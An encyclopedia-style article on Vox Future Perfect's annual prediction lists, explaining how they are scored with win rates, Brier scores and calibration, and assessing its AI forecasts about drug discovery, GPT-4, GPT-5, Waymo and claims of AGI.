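# Vox Future Perfect's yearly predictions about AI and how they scored

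## How the yearly lists are made and graded

Future Perfect is a section of the American news site Vox. It opened in 2018 to cover what its founders considered the world's most important subjects, especially those that other outlets neglect. Around 1 January each year, its staff publish a list of predictions for the next twelve months, each with a probability. At the end of the year, they publish a scorecard that grades each prediction. Most of the predictions are about elections, economic figures, disease, farm animals or sport. Most lists also include a few about AI, such as whether AI will discover a drug good enough for clinical trials or whether a leading company will claim to have built a machine with general intelligence. The writers use the same methods to set probabilities for the AI predictions and grade them as they do for the others.

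The reporters Dylan Matthews, Kelsey Piper and Sigal Samuel wrote the early lists. *22 things we think will happen in 2022* (Matthews, Piper and Samuel, 2022) came out on New Year's Day, and later lists have kept to that date. Piper has since left Vox and writes for The Argument, an online magazine. Six writers graded the 2025 list under the editor Bryan Walsh, and for *26 things we think will happen in 2026* (Vox, 2026) the staff brought in colleagues from other parts of the site.

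The yearly lists began with 2019, a year earlier than that last article implies when it describes 2026 as the seventh year in a row. Vox's *We tried to predict what would happen in 2019* (2020) grades the 2019 list, and the forecasting website Metaculus linked to that article when it collected the 2020 predictions. The 2019 list already used the same format. One item predicted, at 70 percent, that neither India nor China would enter a recession, and the grader marked it correct. The grader added that India's true growth was probably lower than the official figure and offered to correct the verdict if the error proved large enough to matter.

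### Where the probabilities come from

The writers have no common method. In Vox's *22 predictions we made in 2022, and the 6 we got wrong* (2022), Piper explained that she forecasts an economic figure by looking at how it has behaved over several years, working out how often such a prediction would come true by chance, and then adjusting a little for present circumstances. Choosing the years is difficult. US unemployment had rarely been below 4 percent over two decades, but it generally had been in the few years before Covid. Piper used the shorter period and gave an 80 percent chance that unemployment would fall below 4 percent by November 2022, when it was 3.7 percent.

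Matthews relied more on other people's forecasts, though he sometimes departed from them. His 60 percent for Norway to win the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics came from the data firm Gracenote. He relied on court reporters and a prediction market for his 65 percent that the Supreme Court would overturn Roe v. Wade. He went against the polls in giving Jair Bolsonaro a 55 percent chance of re-election in Brazil, and Bolsonaro lost. He also gave the film *Belfast* 55 percent to win the Best Picture Oscar, when three betting sites had it as the favourite but gave it a lower chance. It lost, and he conceded that the bookmakers had been right.

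A probability is of little use until the writer has defined what would count as the event happening. Writing these resolution criteria sometimes takes more care than choosing the probability. In the 2022 list, "inflation" meant one particular price index, excluding food and energy, averaged over the first three quarters because the fourth quarter's data would arrive too late. For 2025, Matthews defined the end of Donald Trump and Elon Musk's friendship as one of them publicly and unambiguously disparaging the other three times.

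### Right, wrong and undecided

The writer who made a prediction usually grades it too, and signs the verdict. The writer knows what the wording was supposed to mean, but may grade generously. Samuel gave a 70 percent chance that the Biden administration would set the social cost of carbon, an official estimate of the damage done by a ton of carbon dioxide, at $100 or more. At the end of 2022, one agency had proposed $190 but there was no final figure, and she marked the prediction "partially right". In *Who Predicted 2022* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander, who had borrowed the question for a forecasting contest, ruled it false as written. His reading is better, because the administration had not yet set the number.

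Vox's totals do not always match its grades for individual predictions. For 2021, Matthews, Samuel and Piper (2021) counted 13 of 22 predictions as right in *22 predictions we made in 2021, and the 13 we got right*. For 2022, Vox's introduction counts 12 predictions as definitely correct, two as at least partially right and six as wrong, which accounts for only 20 of the 22. The labels on the individual items give 14 right, one partially right, one "probably right" (that 2022 would be warmer than 2021) and six wrong. For 2025, Vox's *The 19 predictions that came true in 2025* (2025) counts 19 correct predictions, four incorrect and two undecided.

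Every item on the 2022 list had a probability of 55 percent or more, so a prediction was right if the event happened. The 2025 list included many events that the writers thought unlikely, so Vox marked a call correct if the event had a probability above 50 percent and happened, or below 50 percent and did not happen. The reverse was incorrect. If the outcome was not yet known, the item was undecided and counted as half a win, so 19 wins and two undecided items out of 25 gave a "winning percentage" of .800.

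Both undecided items depended on information that wasn't out yet. Argentina's inflation was 31.3 percent in October, just above the prediction's 30 percent threshold, and the year's last figures were still to come. The other item depended on whether new federal dietary guidelines would advise Americans to avoid ultra-processed foods, and their release had been delayed to January. Counting an undecided prediction as half a win is arbitrary.

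A larger fault of the 50 percent rule is that it ignores how far a probability is from 50 percent. Matthews gave 5 percent to the abolition of the Department of Education and 30 percent to the repeal of the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law. Neither happened, so both forecasts count equally as correct, though the first was far more confident. Repeal also came closer to happening. Matthews had listed five changes to the law, any three of which would count as repeal, and he judged that the year's big budget bill made two of them.

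The same fault appears when an event given a low probability happens. Dylan Scott gave a 30 percent chance that a betting scandal would lead to the suspension of at least one All-Star in the four major American sports. In November, police arrested the baseball pitcher Emmanuel Clase, a three-time All-Star, on charges of rigging pitches for gamblers. His league put him on paid leave, which Scott decided to treat as a suspension. The prediction therefore counted as incorrect, although a 30 percent forecast means that the event should happen about three times in ten. If none of a forecaster's 30 percent events ever happened, the probabilities would be too high, but every prediction would count as correct.

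A forecaster could therefore raise such a total by including more unlikely events. Twenty accurate forecasts of 5 percent would produce 19 correct calls on average. Nobody at Vox appears to be doing this deliberately, but the share of unlikely events on a list still affects the percentage it gets right, so years with different shares are hard to compare.

A prediction can also be correct because its threshold was very low. Kenny Torrella gave a 55 percent chance that antibiotic sales for American livestock would rise by at least 0.5 percent. Sales rose 15.8 percent, and he said he had badly underestimated the change.

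### Scoring the probability itself

Forecasters usually prefer a measure that accounts for how far each probability was from the outcome. The most common is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability (as a fraction) and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. Answering 50 percent to every question scores 0.25 each time, so 0.25 is a natural baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

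For example, Walsh put a 75 percent chance on a ceasefire in Ukraine in 2025, by which he meant a durable pause in the fighting. There was no ceasefire, so his Brier score is 0.75 squared, or 0.56. A forecast of 44 percent would have scored 0.44 squared, or 0.19. The 50 percent rule would count Walsh's forecast as wrong and the 44 percent forecast as right, which gives the lower forecast too much credit because it only weakly predicts that there would be no ceasefire. The Brier score depends on how far each forecast was from the outcome. Walsh said he had given too much weight to war-weariness and too little to how badly both sides wanted not to lose.

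The Brier score for the 23 predictions for 2025 that Vox resolved averages about 0.155, comfortably better than the 0.25 that answering 50 percent throughout would score. The 2022 average, counting the carbon item as false and the temperature item as true, is about 0.233, which is hardly better than 0.25. Matthews had given 95 percent to the Democrats losing both houses of Congress in 2022, but they kept the Senate. That miss added 0.90 to the year's total, more than a sixth of it. He wrote afterwards that he felt worse about the overconfidence than about the error, because 95 percent had been reasonable for the House but much too high for the Senate.

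A second test measures calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent of them should happen. A whole list of predictions can provide a little evidence of calibration, but a single prediction cannot, because an event may fail to happen even if 70 percent was the right probability. If the probabilities are sound, a prediction at 75 percent has a 0.75 chance of being a correct call, and one at 20 percent has a 0.80 chance, because the call is correct if the event does not happen. Adding up these chances for the 23 resolved predictions of 2025 gives an expected total of 16.55 correct calls, compared with the writers' actual total of 19.

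That is about two and a half calls better than their own probabilities implied. If the items are independent, the standard deviation, the usual size of the swing from luck alone, is about 2.1 calls, so a gap of 2.45 is well within chance. With only 23 items, the results can't distinguish a good forecaster from a moderately poor one, so they don't show whether the writers were too timid or well calibrated.

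The probabilities on the 2022 list implied 15.55 correct predictions, and on a strict reading 15 were correct. By that count, the list was almost perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score was still poor because the misses were on predictions the writers had been confident about: the Senate (95 percent), low inflation (80 percent) and a new Covid variant of concern (75 percent). The difference between 0.233 in one year and 0.155 in another does not prove improvement. If every stated probability had been exactly right, both lists would have had an expected score of about 0.19, and each differed from that by roughly as much as chance could explain.

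Longer records support firmer conclusions about calibration. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy reviewed 743 resolved predictions by its staff and found that they were reasonably well calibrated overall but overconfident when they gave probabilities of 90 percent or more. Their average Brier score was 0.217.

### Comparing one forecaster with another

Comparing that 0.217 with Vox's 0.155 does not show that the journalists are the better forecasters, as Alexander explained in 2021. He was writing about Matthew Yglesias, a former Vox journalist who had just published 25 predictions. He began with praise, saying that as far as he knew, Matthews, Piper and Samuel had been the first professional journalists to post predictions in a form that readers could check. He traced the demand for checkable predictions to the Iraq War, when commentators said confidently that Saddam Hussein had weapons of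 mass destruction, were wrong, and kept their standing as authorities.

Alexander objected that a score depends on the questions as much as on the person. Someone who predicts each day's sunrise with 100 percent confidence can reach any score they like. Yglesias wasn't doing this, but questions only slightly easier than someone else's would still raise his score. Giving everyone the same questions would address this, but Alexander pointed out that part of being a good commentator is knowing which subjects to leave alone. He also doubted that a New Year's list had much to do with the work readers judge a writer by. He suggested attaching predictions to the articles that imply them, and comparing a commentator's probabilities with a prediction market's on the subjects the commentator chooses to write about.

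Alexander gave his own probabilities for Vox's items in *Predictions For 2022*. He also ran a contest for that year with two statisticians, Sam Marks and Eric Neyman, in which 508 people gave probabilities for 71 events. Some of the questions came from Vox and some from Yglesias, but neither had entered. On the questions each had answered, Alexander placed Yglesias at the 46th percentile and Future Perfect at the 17th. An entrant who answered 50 percent to every question in the contest would have placed at the 11th.

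He called this a quick calculation and had not double-checked it. The entrants also had the advantage of answering after Vox had published, though they could spend no more than five minutes researching each question. The contest's scoring rule penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does, with a miss at 95 percent penalized more than four times as much as a miss at 50 percent, so the Senate prediction would have hurt Vox's result. Still, the placing agrees with Vox's weak Brier score for that year, and it is better evidence than Vox's own .636 "batting average", which sounds respectable only because Vox's figure has no comparison.

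Vox does not claim much for its totals. Walsh wrote in the 2025 scorecard that the point was "less to keep score than to get better at forecasting", and in 2022 he presented the exercise as a way for journalists to hold themselves to account. Some of the lessons the writers drew are useful. After the dietary guidelines failed to appear, Marina Bolotnikova resolved to avoid predictions that depend on the federal government publishing something on time. Other lessons are doubtful. Matthews had put the chance of Justice Stephen Breyer retiring at 55 percent, and he later decided that this was probably underconfident because Ruth Bader Ginsburg's refusal to retire under Obama had so badly hurt the causes she and Breyer cared about. But he had already cited Ginsburg's example in arguing for the prediction, and one outcome can hardly settle whether 55 should have been 70.

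A regular comparison with other forecasters would help more, and Metaculus has provided one on and off since the second list. In 2020, with Future Perfect's approval, Metaculus turned the predictions into a series of 17 questions for its users, though the question about a US invasion of Iran set a higher bar than Vox's prediction and the one about China's internment of Uyghurs set a lower one. Where a question's wording was ambiguous, Metaculus would defer to Vox's own scorecard, so the journalists were in effect judging a comparison that included their own forecasts. Metaculus ran similar series for 2021 (*Future Perfect 2021 Series*) and 2022 (christian, 2022, *Vox Future Perfect Predictions for 2022*).

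For 2025, Vox and Metaculus worked together from the start. Metaculus hosted the questions before Vox published its list, offered $2,500 in prizes, and arranged for its users' combined forecasts to appear on Vox's site. Alexander had noticed that Yglesias's rivals on Metaculus had two extra months to watch events and could see his numbers before choosing their own. The 2025 timing removed this problem because users could enter their forecasts before 1 January, without having seen Vox's.

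## The first AI predictions, for 2019 to 2023

AI was a minor subject on the early lists. The lists for 2020 to 2023 each had one or two AI-related items, and Samuel wrote three of the four for 2021 to 2023. Most of these items predicted another example of something that had already happened, which made them likely to come true. Loose wording made some of them hard to grade.

### Facial recognition and protein folding

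Only one of the 17 questions that Metaculus drew from the 2020 list was connected with AI. That question was whether at least three more cities would ban facial recognition software. Its connection with AI is borderline, because the outcome depended on city councils and required no advance in the software.

The bans came, and the question resolved as yes. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* page, which also displays this older question, gives a combined forecast of 87 percent from 109 people, which would earn a Brier score of 0.017. Comparing that with a prediction made at New Year would be unfair, since Metaculus users can revise their forecasts as news comes in. The site's own scoring rewards being right early. The crowd scored only 18.7 points, while a forecast of 87 percent held throughout would have scored about 80, so either the crowd became confident late or the question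 settled long before its closing date.

For 2021, Samuel gave a 75 percent chance that "an AI breakthrough will lead to a game-changing advance in biology". In Vox's *Our predictions for 2021, from the Biden presidency to Covid-19* (2021), she cited two results from the year before. Researchers had found new types of antibiotic by training a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to predict which of 107 million molecules would kill bacteria. AlphaFold, a system from the AI company DeepMind, had solved the 50-year-old "protein folding problem" of working out a protein's shape from its sequence. Samuel thought the field was moving fast enough to produce at least one more breakthrough of that size in 2021.

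She set no test for "game-changing", but there was a strong candidate in 2021. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, scientists had established the shapes of only about a third of human proteins by June 2021, after nearly a century of work. In July, two groups reported using AI to predict the shape of nearly every one. The journal *Science* named this its breakthrough of the year. In December, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) published an article with a title close to Samuel's phrase, *Artificial intelligence — a scientific game changer in 2021*, though EMBL had reason to be enthusiastic because it was DeepMind's partner in publishing the predicted shapes.

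It seems better to grade Samuel's prediction by its own wording, because she attached the 75 percent to those words. They allowed an earlier breakthrough to lead to a later advance, and going from a third of human proteins to nearly all of them is a large advance, so the Brier score is 0.06. A strict grader could object that she specified a new breakthrough in 2021 in her explanation. AlphaFold was already part of her evidence from 2020, so the July results might count only as the completion of the old breakthrough, which would make the score 0.56.

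### A drug "promising enough for clinical trials"

After the protein results, sceptics said that new drugs based on them would be a long way off. For 2022, Samuel predicted, at 85 percent, that "AI will discover a new drug", or "an old drug fit for new purposes", that was "promising enough for clinical trials". Vox graded the prediction correct, which gives it a Brier score of 0.02. Whether it deserved that grade depends on what "discover" and "promising enough" mean.

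Many drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body, so chemists look for a molecule with the right shape to fit it. An AI system can help by predicting the protein's shape, ranking millions of known molecules, or proposing new ones. People still choose the disease, make the molecule and test it in the laboratory before giving it to patients. A fair number of drugs qualify if "discover" means that software picked out the molecule, but it is doubtful that any qualified in 2022 if it means that AI did most of the work. When Samuel graded the item, she wrote that at least 23 "AI-assisted" treatments were in clinical trials, which is a weaker description than "discovered by AI" because software may have sped up only one step.

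"Promising enough for clinical trials" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a company has announced a molecule and says it intends to test it in people, that a regulator has permitted a trial, or, most strictly, that a trial has begun. The drug Samuel named met the first and easiest of these standards. In May 2022, Insilico Medicine announced a candidate treatment for Covid-19, and its chief scientific officer, Feng Ren, said it was committed to getting the molecule into trials as fast as possible. The judgment that the drug was promising enough therefore came from its developer, which had an interest in saying so. Samuel didn't describe what the AI had contributed.

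Her grade is still defensible. A drug can be "promising enough for" a trial before the trial starts, and she offered Insilico's drug as one example among several. But the threshold is low, since a company can meet it with an announcement. The figure of 23 treatments adds little support, because it counts everything in trials at the end of 2022, regardless of when it was discovered.

The same kind of event had also happened several times before the year began. Samuel herself listed four AI discoveries from 2020 and 2021: a type of antibiotic, a drug for patients with tumours, a drug for psychosis in Alzheimer's disease, and a pill for obsessive-compulsive disorder that was to be the first AI-designed drug tested on humans. The item therefore predicted that such announcements would continue for another twelve months.

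Samuel's four examples allow a rough check of her 85 percent, though there is no sign that she calculated it this way. Four discoveries in two years is an average of two a year. If discoveries arrive independently at that rate, the chance of at least one in the following year is 1 − e⁻², or about 86 percent. For the easy version of the item, 85 percent is probably too low, because she listed only a selection of discoveries and thought the trend was accelerating. For the hardest version, in which the same drug is discovered and enters a trial within one calendar year, it would have been much too high.

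Discussing a prediction that Joe Biden would fill four cabinet posts, Piper had written a year earlier that the more detail a prediction contains, the more can go wrong. The drug prediction contained very little detail. Any company could fulfill it with a drug for any disease, and the drug did not have to be new.

The introduction to the 2022 scorecard listed among the year's successes that AI would "make its presence felt in drug discovery". This was a broader claim than Samuel's, and a reader could easily take the grade as evidence for it. That September, the news site Salon (2022) argued that AI had mattered little in the development of Covid treatments and vaccines, and that many scientists did not expect it to revolutionize drug development, mainly because it cannot replace clinical trials, which are the longest and usually the most expensive part of the process. This is compatible with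 Samuel's prediction, which went only as far as the start of trials.

The trials so far support the sceptics. In 2023, around two dozen drugs developed with some help from AI were in trials or about to enter them, according to a count relayed by the North Carolina Medical Society in *MIT Technology Review Looks at What is Happening with Artificial Intelligence*. Adityo Prakash, chief executive of the drug company Verseon, told *MIT Technology Review* he was sceptical of anyone who claimed to predict perfectly which molecules could get through the gut. By October 2025, according to Science Friday's *AI Was Supposed To Discover New Drugs. Where Are They?* (2025), regulators had approved none of the AI-designed drugs that had reached trials. Venture capital for the field had collapsed and many of its startups had closed.

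The radio programme Science Friday spoke of only a "few" AI-designed drugs in trials, while the earlier counts found about two dozen AI-assisted ones. Much of that gap probably comes from the different definitions. The lack of approvals doesn't make the 2022 prediction wrong, since drugs can take decades to develop and one announced in 2022 would rarely be on sale three years later. It does show that the prediction had little to do with whether patients would benefit, although Samuel, in explaining it, called the result happy news "for all sorts of patients".

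### What Scott Alexander did with the 2022 list

In *Predictions For 2022*, Alexander responded to Vox's predictions using a trading format he took from the blogger Zvi. He could "buy" a prediction by giving it a higher probability, "sell" it by giving it a lower one, or "hold" it by leaving the probability unchanged. He held the drug item at Vox's 85 percent, without comment.

Alexander's agreement is weak support for Samuel's 85 percent on the drug question. He started from Vox's figure each time and kept to the same five-minute limit as his entrants, so leaving a figure unchanged may mean only that he had no opinion. He did so on 11 of the 22 items. His contest also used his numbers for any answers that entrants left blank, so anyone who skipped the drug question would have been given 85 percent too.

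When he disagreed with Vox, he usually improved the forecast. He bought three items and sold five outright. He also sold a sixth, on unemployment, provided Vox meant the rate in November itself, and he skipped two that events had already settled or changed. Six of the eight unconditional changes had better Brier scores than Vox's forecasts. Together the eight lowered the total score by about 0.47. Nearly half of that came from *Belfast*, which he cut from 55 to 30 percent because he trusted the betting markets over one journalist.

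Vox gave a 70 percent chance that at least one country would have vaccinated less than 10 percent of its people against Covid by November. Alexander raised this to 95 percent, his largest increase, because there are many countries and, as far as he knew, North Korea was refusing all vaccines. By December, seven countries were below 10 percent.

He also cut the chance that Democrats would lose both houses of Congress from 95 to 90 percent, arguing that 95 percent for both implied 97.5 percent for each. That arithmetic treats the two results as independent, but a national swing tends to move both houses in the same direction, so the implied figure for each was probably closer to 95. The cut still improved the score. The two changes that hurt the score were slight reductions in the odds on the fall of Roe v. Wade and on Chinese economic growth, both of which happened.

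### Biased image models and GPT-4

The next year's list, Vox's *23 things we think will happen in 2023* (2023), had two AI items. In one, Samuel gave a 90 percent chance that an AI company would "knowingly release" a text-to-image or text-to-video model "that exhibits bias". Several such models had appeared in 2022, including OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, and critics had found racial and gender bias in their pictures. Samuel expected the pattern to continue because companies had a lot to gain from releasing new models and no regulation compelled them to do better. She quoted researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who had written that there were strong economic incentives to build such models and strong prestige incentives to announce them.

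This time she explained how she would grade the prediction. A company would count as acting "knowingly" if it acknowledged the bias in a model card, the document that describes a model's uses and limits, or if it trained the model on data known to be full of bias. Experts or journalists with access to the model would decide whether it was biased. These conditions are much clearer than those for the drug prediction, but they are also easy to meet, since one model from one company would be enough.

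Under these criteria, a company that tests its model and publishes the faults it finds has proved that it acted knowingly, while a company that never tests counts only if its training data was notorious. The prediction therefore couldn't separate careless companies from candid ones. OpenAI fulfilled it in October 2023 with DALL-E 3, an image model whose system card acknowledged that by default it tended to show people who looked white, female and young. Samuel had given the prediction a 90 percent probability, which results in a Brier score of 0.01.

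Matthews wrote the other item, "OpenAI will release GPT-4", and gave it a 60 percent chance. GPT is OpenAI's series of language models, which are programs that produce text. The first came out in the summer of 2018, GPT-2 in early 2019 and GPT-3 in the summer of 2020. At the end of November 2022, OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT and announced that it had created GPT-3.5. Matthews found the new model's writing much more convincing than GPT-3's, but OpenAI did not consider the advance large enough to call it GPT-4. His prediction was therefore partly about what the company would call its next model.

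Matthews had two main pieces of evidence. The releases seemed to be slowing down, which suggested a longer wait for GPT-4. But Kevin Roose of the New York Times had reported rumours that it would arrive in 2023, and Kyle Wiggers of TechCrunch had written, more cautiously, that it might come "as soon as 2023". Matthews gave the rumours some weight and concluded that a release was more likely than not, though he was "not confident at all".

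The slowdown was weaker evidence against a 2023 release than he suggested. GPT-2 came about eight months after GPT-1, and GPT-3 about sixteen months after GPT-2. If the gap had doubled again, GPT-4 would have been due in early 2023. Two intervals are a weak basis for any forecast, but these gave no reason to expect a release after 2023.

In *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made seven predictions for 2023 about what would follow ChatGPT. More than a million people had signed up to try ChatGPT in less than two weeks, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason not to delay GPT-4.

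OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, more than nine months before the forecast year ended. Matthews's 60 percent forecast has a Brier score of 0.16, the worst among the AI predictions on these lists that clearly came true, although its outcome was the least open to dispute. An 80 percent forecast would have scored 0.04. The rumours and the public's response to ChatGPT would probably have justified a forecast closer to 80 percent, but nobody outside OpenAI could be sure of its schedule in December.

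## ChatGPT-5, Waymo and a claim of AGI: the predictions for 2024 and 2025

In the 2024 list, Bryan Walsh gave a 75 percent chance that "OpenAI will release ChatGPT-5 by the end of November 2024". He was more confident than Matthews had been about GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than eight months after his deadline. His Brier score was 0.56, the same as for his prediction a year later about a ceasefire in Ukraine.

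### A model by another name

Walsh relied on Metaculus, where the median forecast for the release was September 2024. This means the forecasters collectively saw a 50 percent chance of a release by then. Walsh's deadline was about two and a half months later, which leaves the question of how much the extra time raised that chance.

If a release was equally likely in each month of 2024, given that it had not happened yet, a 50 percent chance by mid-September implies about a 59 percent chance by the end of November. Reaching 75 percent by the same reasoning requires assuming that OpenAI would release nothing before July and that the chance would then rise quickly. Some forecasters may have believed that, but the median alone doesn't imply it. A forecast of 59 percent would still have been wrong, with a Brier score of 0.35.

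The timing of earlier releases was also a reason to expect a longer wait. Nearly three years had passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and Walsh's deadline allowed less than 21 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The actual gap was about 29 months. OpenAI had far more money and customers than in 2020 and might well have moved faster, but Walsh's 75 percent probability gave little weight to the chance that it wouldn't.

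Walsh was worried about the aftermath of Sam Altman's firing. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman, its chief executive, in November 2023 and taken him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Several senior people left during 2024, but OpenAI kept releasing models, though under other names.

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, which could handle speech and images as well as text. On 12 September, in the month of the Metaculus median, it released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through a problem in a long series of written steps before answering. OpenAI considered o1 different enough from its earlier models to restart the numbering at 1. The full version followed on 5 December, five days after Walsh's deadline. The Deep View (2024), a newsletter, also listed o3 among the year's releases, but OpenAI demonstrated that model in December without making it available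 to the public.

In March 2024 Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that OpenAI would release "an amazing new model this year" but that he didn't know what the company would call it. Rumours about GPT-5 continued. According to All-In Predictions (2025), a site that checks forecasts made on the *All-In* podcast, a speaker on the show passed on talk in April 2024 that the model would come out "any day, week or month", but that forecast also failed.

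If Walsh had predicted an ability instead of a name, he would probably have been right about mathematics but probably wrong about writing. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 13 percent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and o1 solved 83 percent. The o1 preview, which people could use before the deadline, did less well than the full o1 but far better than GPT-4o. On some ordinary language tasks, however, OpenAI's own raters did not prefer the preview to GPT-4o. A prediction that OpenAI would release a model better than GPT-4 across the board, as GPT-4 had been better than GPT-3, would therefore have been open to dispute.

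*Will OpenAI release GPT 5 in 2024*, Struct's prediction market on the same question, had 2,783 traders with money at stake and rules meant to work even if OpenAI chose a different name. A product counted if OpenAI named it GPT-5 or if people recognized it as a successor to GPT-4 in the way that GPT-4 had succeeded GPT-3. A product called GPT-4.5 did not count, and neither did a private test. These rules are better than relying on the name alone, but they don't specify who has to recognize the successor, so traders could disagree about a model like o1.

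A later market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, handled the difficulty differently. *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model* would accept another name only if OpenAI made clear that this was the model everyone had been expecting as GPT-5. That left the decision to OpenAI, but it gave the grader some evidence to cite. In July 2025, traders put the chance of a release before September at 75 percent, the same figure Walsh had chosen for a deadline nine months earlier. The model missed Walsh's deadline but came out before September.

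A model can also be given a name without having the ability people expect from it. Only its own judgment and the likely ridicule stopped OpenAI from calling GPT-4o "GPT-5" in May 2024. If it had, Walsh would have been right about a fairly modest improvement. Matthews's GPT-4 prediction had the same weakness. Predictions like these are easy to grade because they depend on a label, but readers learn little from the grade about how good the machines will be.

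A short list written by one person can do better. In *Grading my 2024 AI predictions*, a forecaster on the forum LessWrong checked a set written in January 2024. The forecaster marked as correct a prediction that publicly available AI assistants would still be too unreliable to work in a web browser for more than 30 seconds without a person watching. The prediction's phrase "useful enough" is loose, and the forecaster graded his or her own work, but the prediction is about what the programs could do, so its meaning doesn't depend on what their makers called them.

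### A new city for Waymo

The other technology prediction from 2024, "Waymo will expand to a new city", given an 80 percent probability, is borderline as an AI prediction. Waymo is a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Its cars depend on AI to see the road and drive, but whether they enter a city also depends on regulators, maps, depots and money.

Waymo could be said to have expanded to a city at any of at least four points: when it announces the plan, when it begins testing there, when it carries invited passengers, or when anyone can order a ride. These can be years apart. In December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Waymo would start testing in Miami in 2025 and charge for rides in 2026. Miami therefore counts as a new city for 2024 only if an announcement is enough.

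Los Angeles is enough to settle the prediction, without counting Miami. California's regulator approved a commercial service there in March 2024, and Waymo began carrying invited riders the same month. In November it opened an area of 80 square miles to anyone who wanted a ride. Waymo (2024) reported that by the end of the year its service covered four metropolitan areas and nearly 500 square miles. Los Angeles still counts as a new city, because few readers would have considered the free rides Waymo gave there on a temporary tour in late 2023 a service.

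The prediction came true, for a Brier score of 0.04. It was fairly safe, because Waymo had said it wanted to operate in Los Angeles and was already driving there. The main uncertainty was whether it would get the permit. California had suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and the regulator could have become more cautious about other companies too. Given that risk, 80 percent looks about right.

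The Waymo and ChatGPT-5 predictions were both about when a company would launch something, and they turned out differently partly because outsiders could follow Waymo's progress more easily. A robotaxi company has to apply for permits and test its cars on public streets, so anyone who follows the permit applications can tell how far along it is. OpenAI could finish, delay or rename a model without telling anyone.

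### Who would claim AGI?

Only one prediction on the 2025 list was about AI. Matthews gave a 30 percent chance that "a major lab will formally claim it has achieved AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Definitions differ widely on how much work it must be able to do and which people it should be compared with.

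Lee (2026) compared several AGI forecasts in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on how anyone could grade them. A Forecasting Research Institute panel of experts and skilled forecasters defined AGI as a system that beats the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs. The panel's median date was 2050. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted AGI for 2027 without defining it. Part of the 23-year difference must come from real disagreement about the pace of progress, but we can't tell how much without Benaich's definition.

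By some definitions, AGI would already have been achieved. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Fortune (2024) that people twenty years earlier would have happily agreed that GPT-4 or Google's Gemini had general intelligence comparable to a human's. Older tests involved more physical tasks. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* says that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines to soon read Shakespeare and grease a car.

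Matthews avoided all this by making a company's claim the test. A grader only has to check whether a company on his list has formally said that it has built AGI, without deciding what AGI is. That is sensible if the aim is a gradable prediction, but the result then depends on what companies say about their systems rather than on what the systems can do. A laboratory could claim AGI for a system that most researchers find unimpressive, or build something remarkable and call it something else.

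The word "formally" mattered because company leaders came close to claiming AGI without quite doing so. In January 2025, days after Vox published the list, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", but he did not say it had built it. In March, *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reported Altman's view that AGI was "coming into view" and many researchers' suspicion that such talk was marketing. When GPT-5 finally came out in August, Altman called it a significant step towards AGI but said it still lacked something important, a remark that gave the Guardian article *‘It’s missing something’* (2025) its headline. The computer scientist David Bader told the newspaper that the rush to claim "superintelligence" had more to do with competitive positioning than with technical breakthroughs.

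No company claimed to have achieved AGI, even though talk of it may be good marketing. One reason is that hinting at AGI brings most of the publicity of claiming it and can't be refuted. A company can say for years that AGI is near, but if it says AGI has arrived, people will look for a simple task at which the system fails. OpenAI also had a legal reason to be careful. The blog post *Predictions for tech, 2025* drew attention to the definition of AGI that OpenAI had agreed with Microsoft, its largest investor, which according to news reports was a system able to generate $100 billion in profits. Declaring AGI would have affected Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, and in October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any such declaration. A formal claim by OpenAI would therefore have had contractual consequences, which made it much less likely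 than an enthusiastic interview.

In explaining the result, Matthews mentioned two signs of the prevailing mood. Anthropic had predicted that AI systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by 2027, and Elon Musk had put the chance that his company's next model, Grok 5, would achieve AGI at "10 percent and rising". Both statements were about the future, and Musk's figure for that one model was a third of the probability Matthews had given for the year.

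Matthews did have a reason to go higher than Musk, since any of many companies could have made the prediction come true. His long list of eligible firms even included Netflix, which, as he said, is not trying to build AGI. If twenty companies each had an independent 1.8 percent chance of making the claim, the chance of at least one claim would be about 30 percent. In practice, only a handful of companies were at all likely to make it, and including Netflix did not raise the chance.

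The list contained only Western companies, an omission he later called foolish. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 and had apparently cost much less to build, which showed that a claim of AGI might come from China. If DeepSeek had made one, the prediction would have been wrong as worded but right as any reader would have understood the headline. No Chinese company claimed AGI in 2025 either, so the omission didn't affect the result.

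### A correct call and a better forecast

Nobody made the claim, so Vox marked the 30 percent forecast as correct, and it earns a Brier score of 0.09. Every lower forecast was also correct and scored better, so 0.09 is less impressive than it looks by itself.

Metaculus asked its users the same thing. *Major AI lab claims to have created AGI in 2025* (RyanBeck, 2024) opened on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI demonstrated o3. By late November 2025, 371 people had made forecasts, and the combined figure was 1 percent. Squaring that gives a score of 0.0001, and Matthews's score would be 900 times higher, but the comparison is unfair because the crowd had by then seen almost eleven months pass without a claim. Someone who began the year at 30 percent, and thought a claim equally likely at any time, should also have come down to about 4 percent by then.

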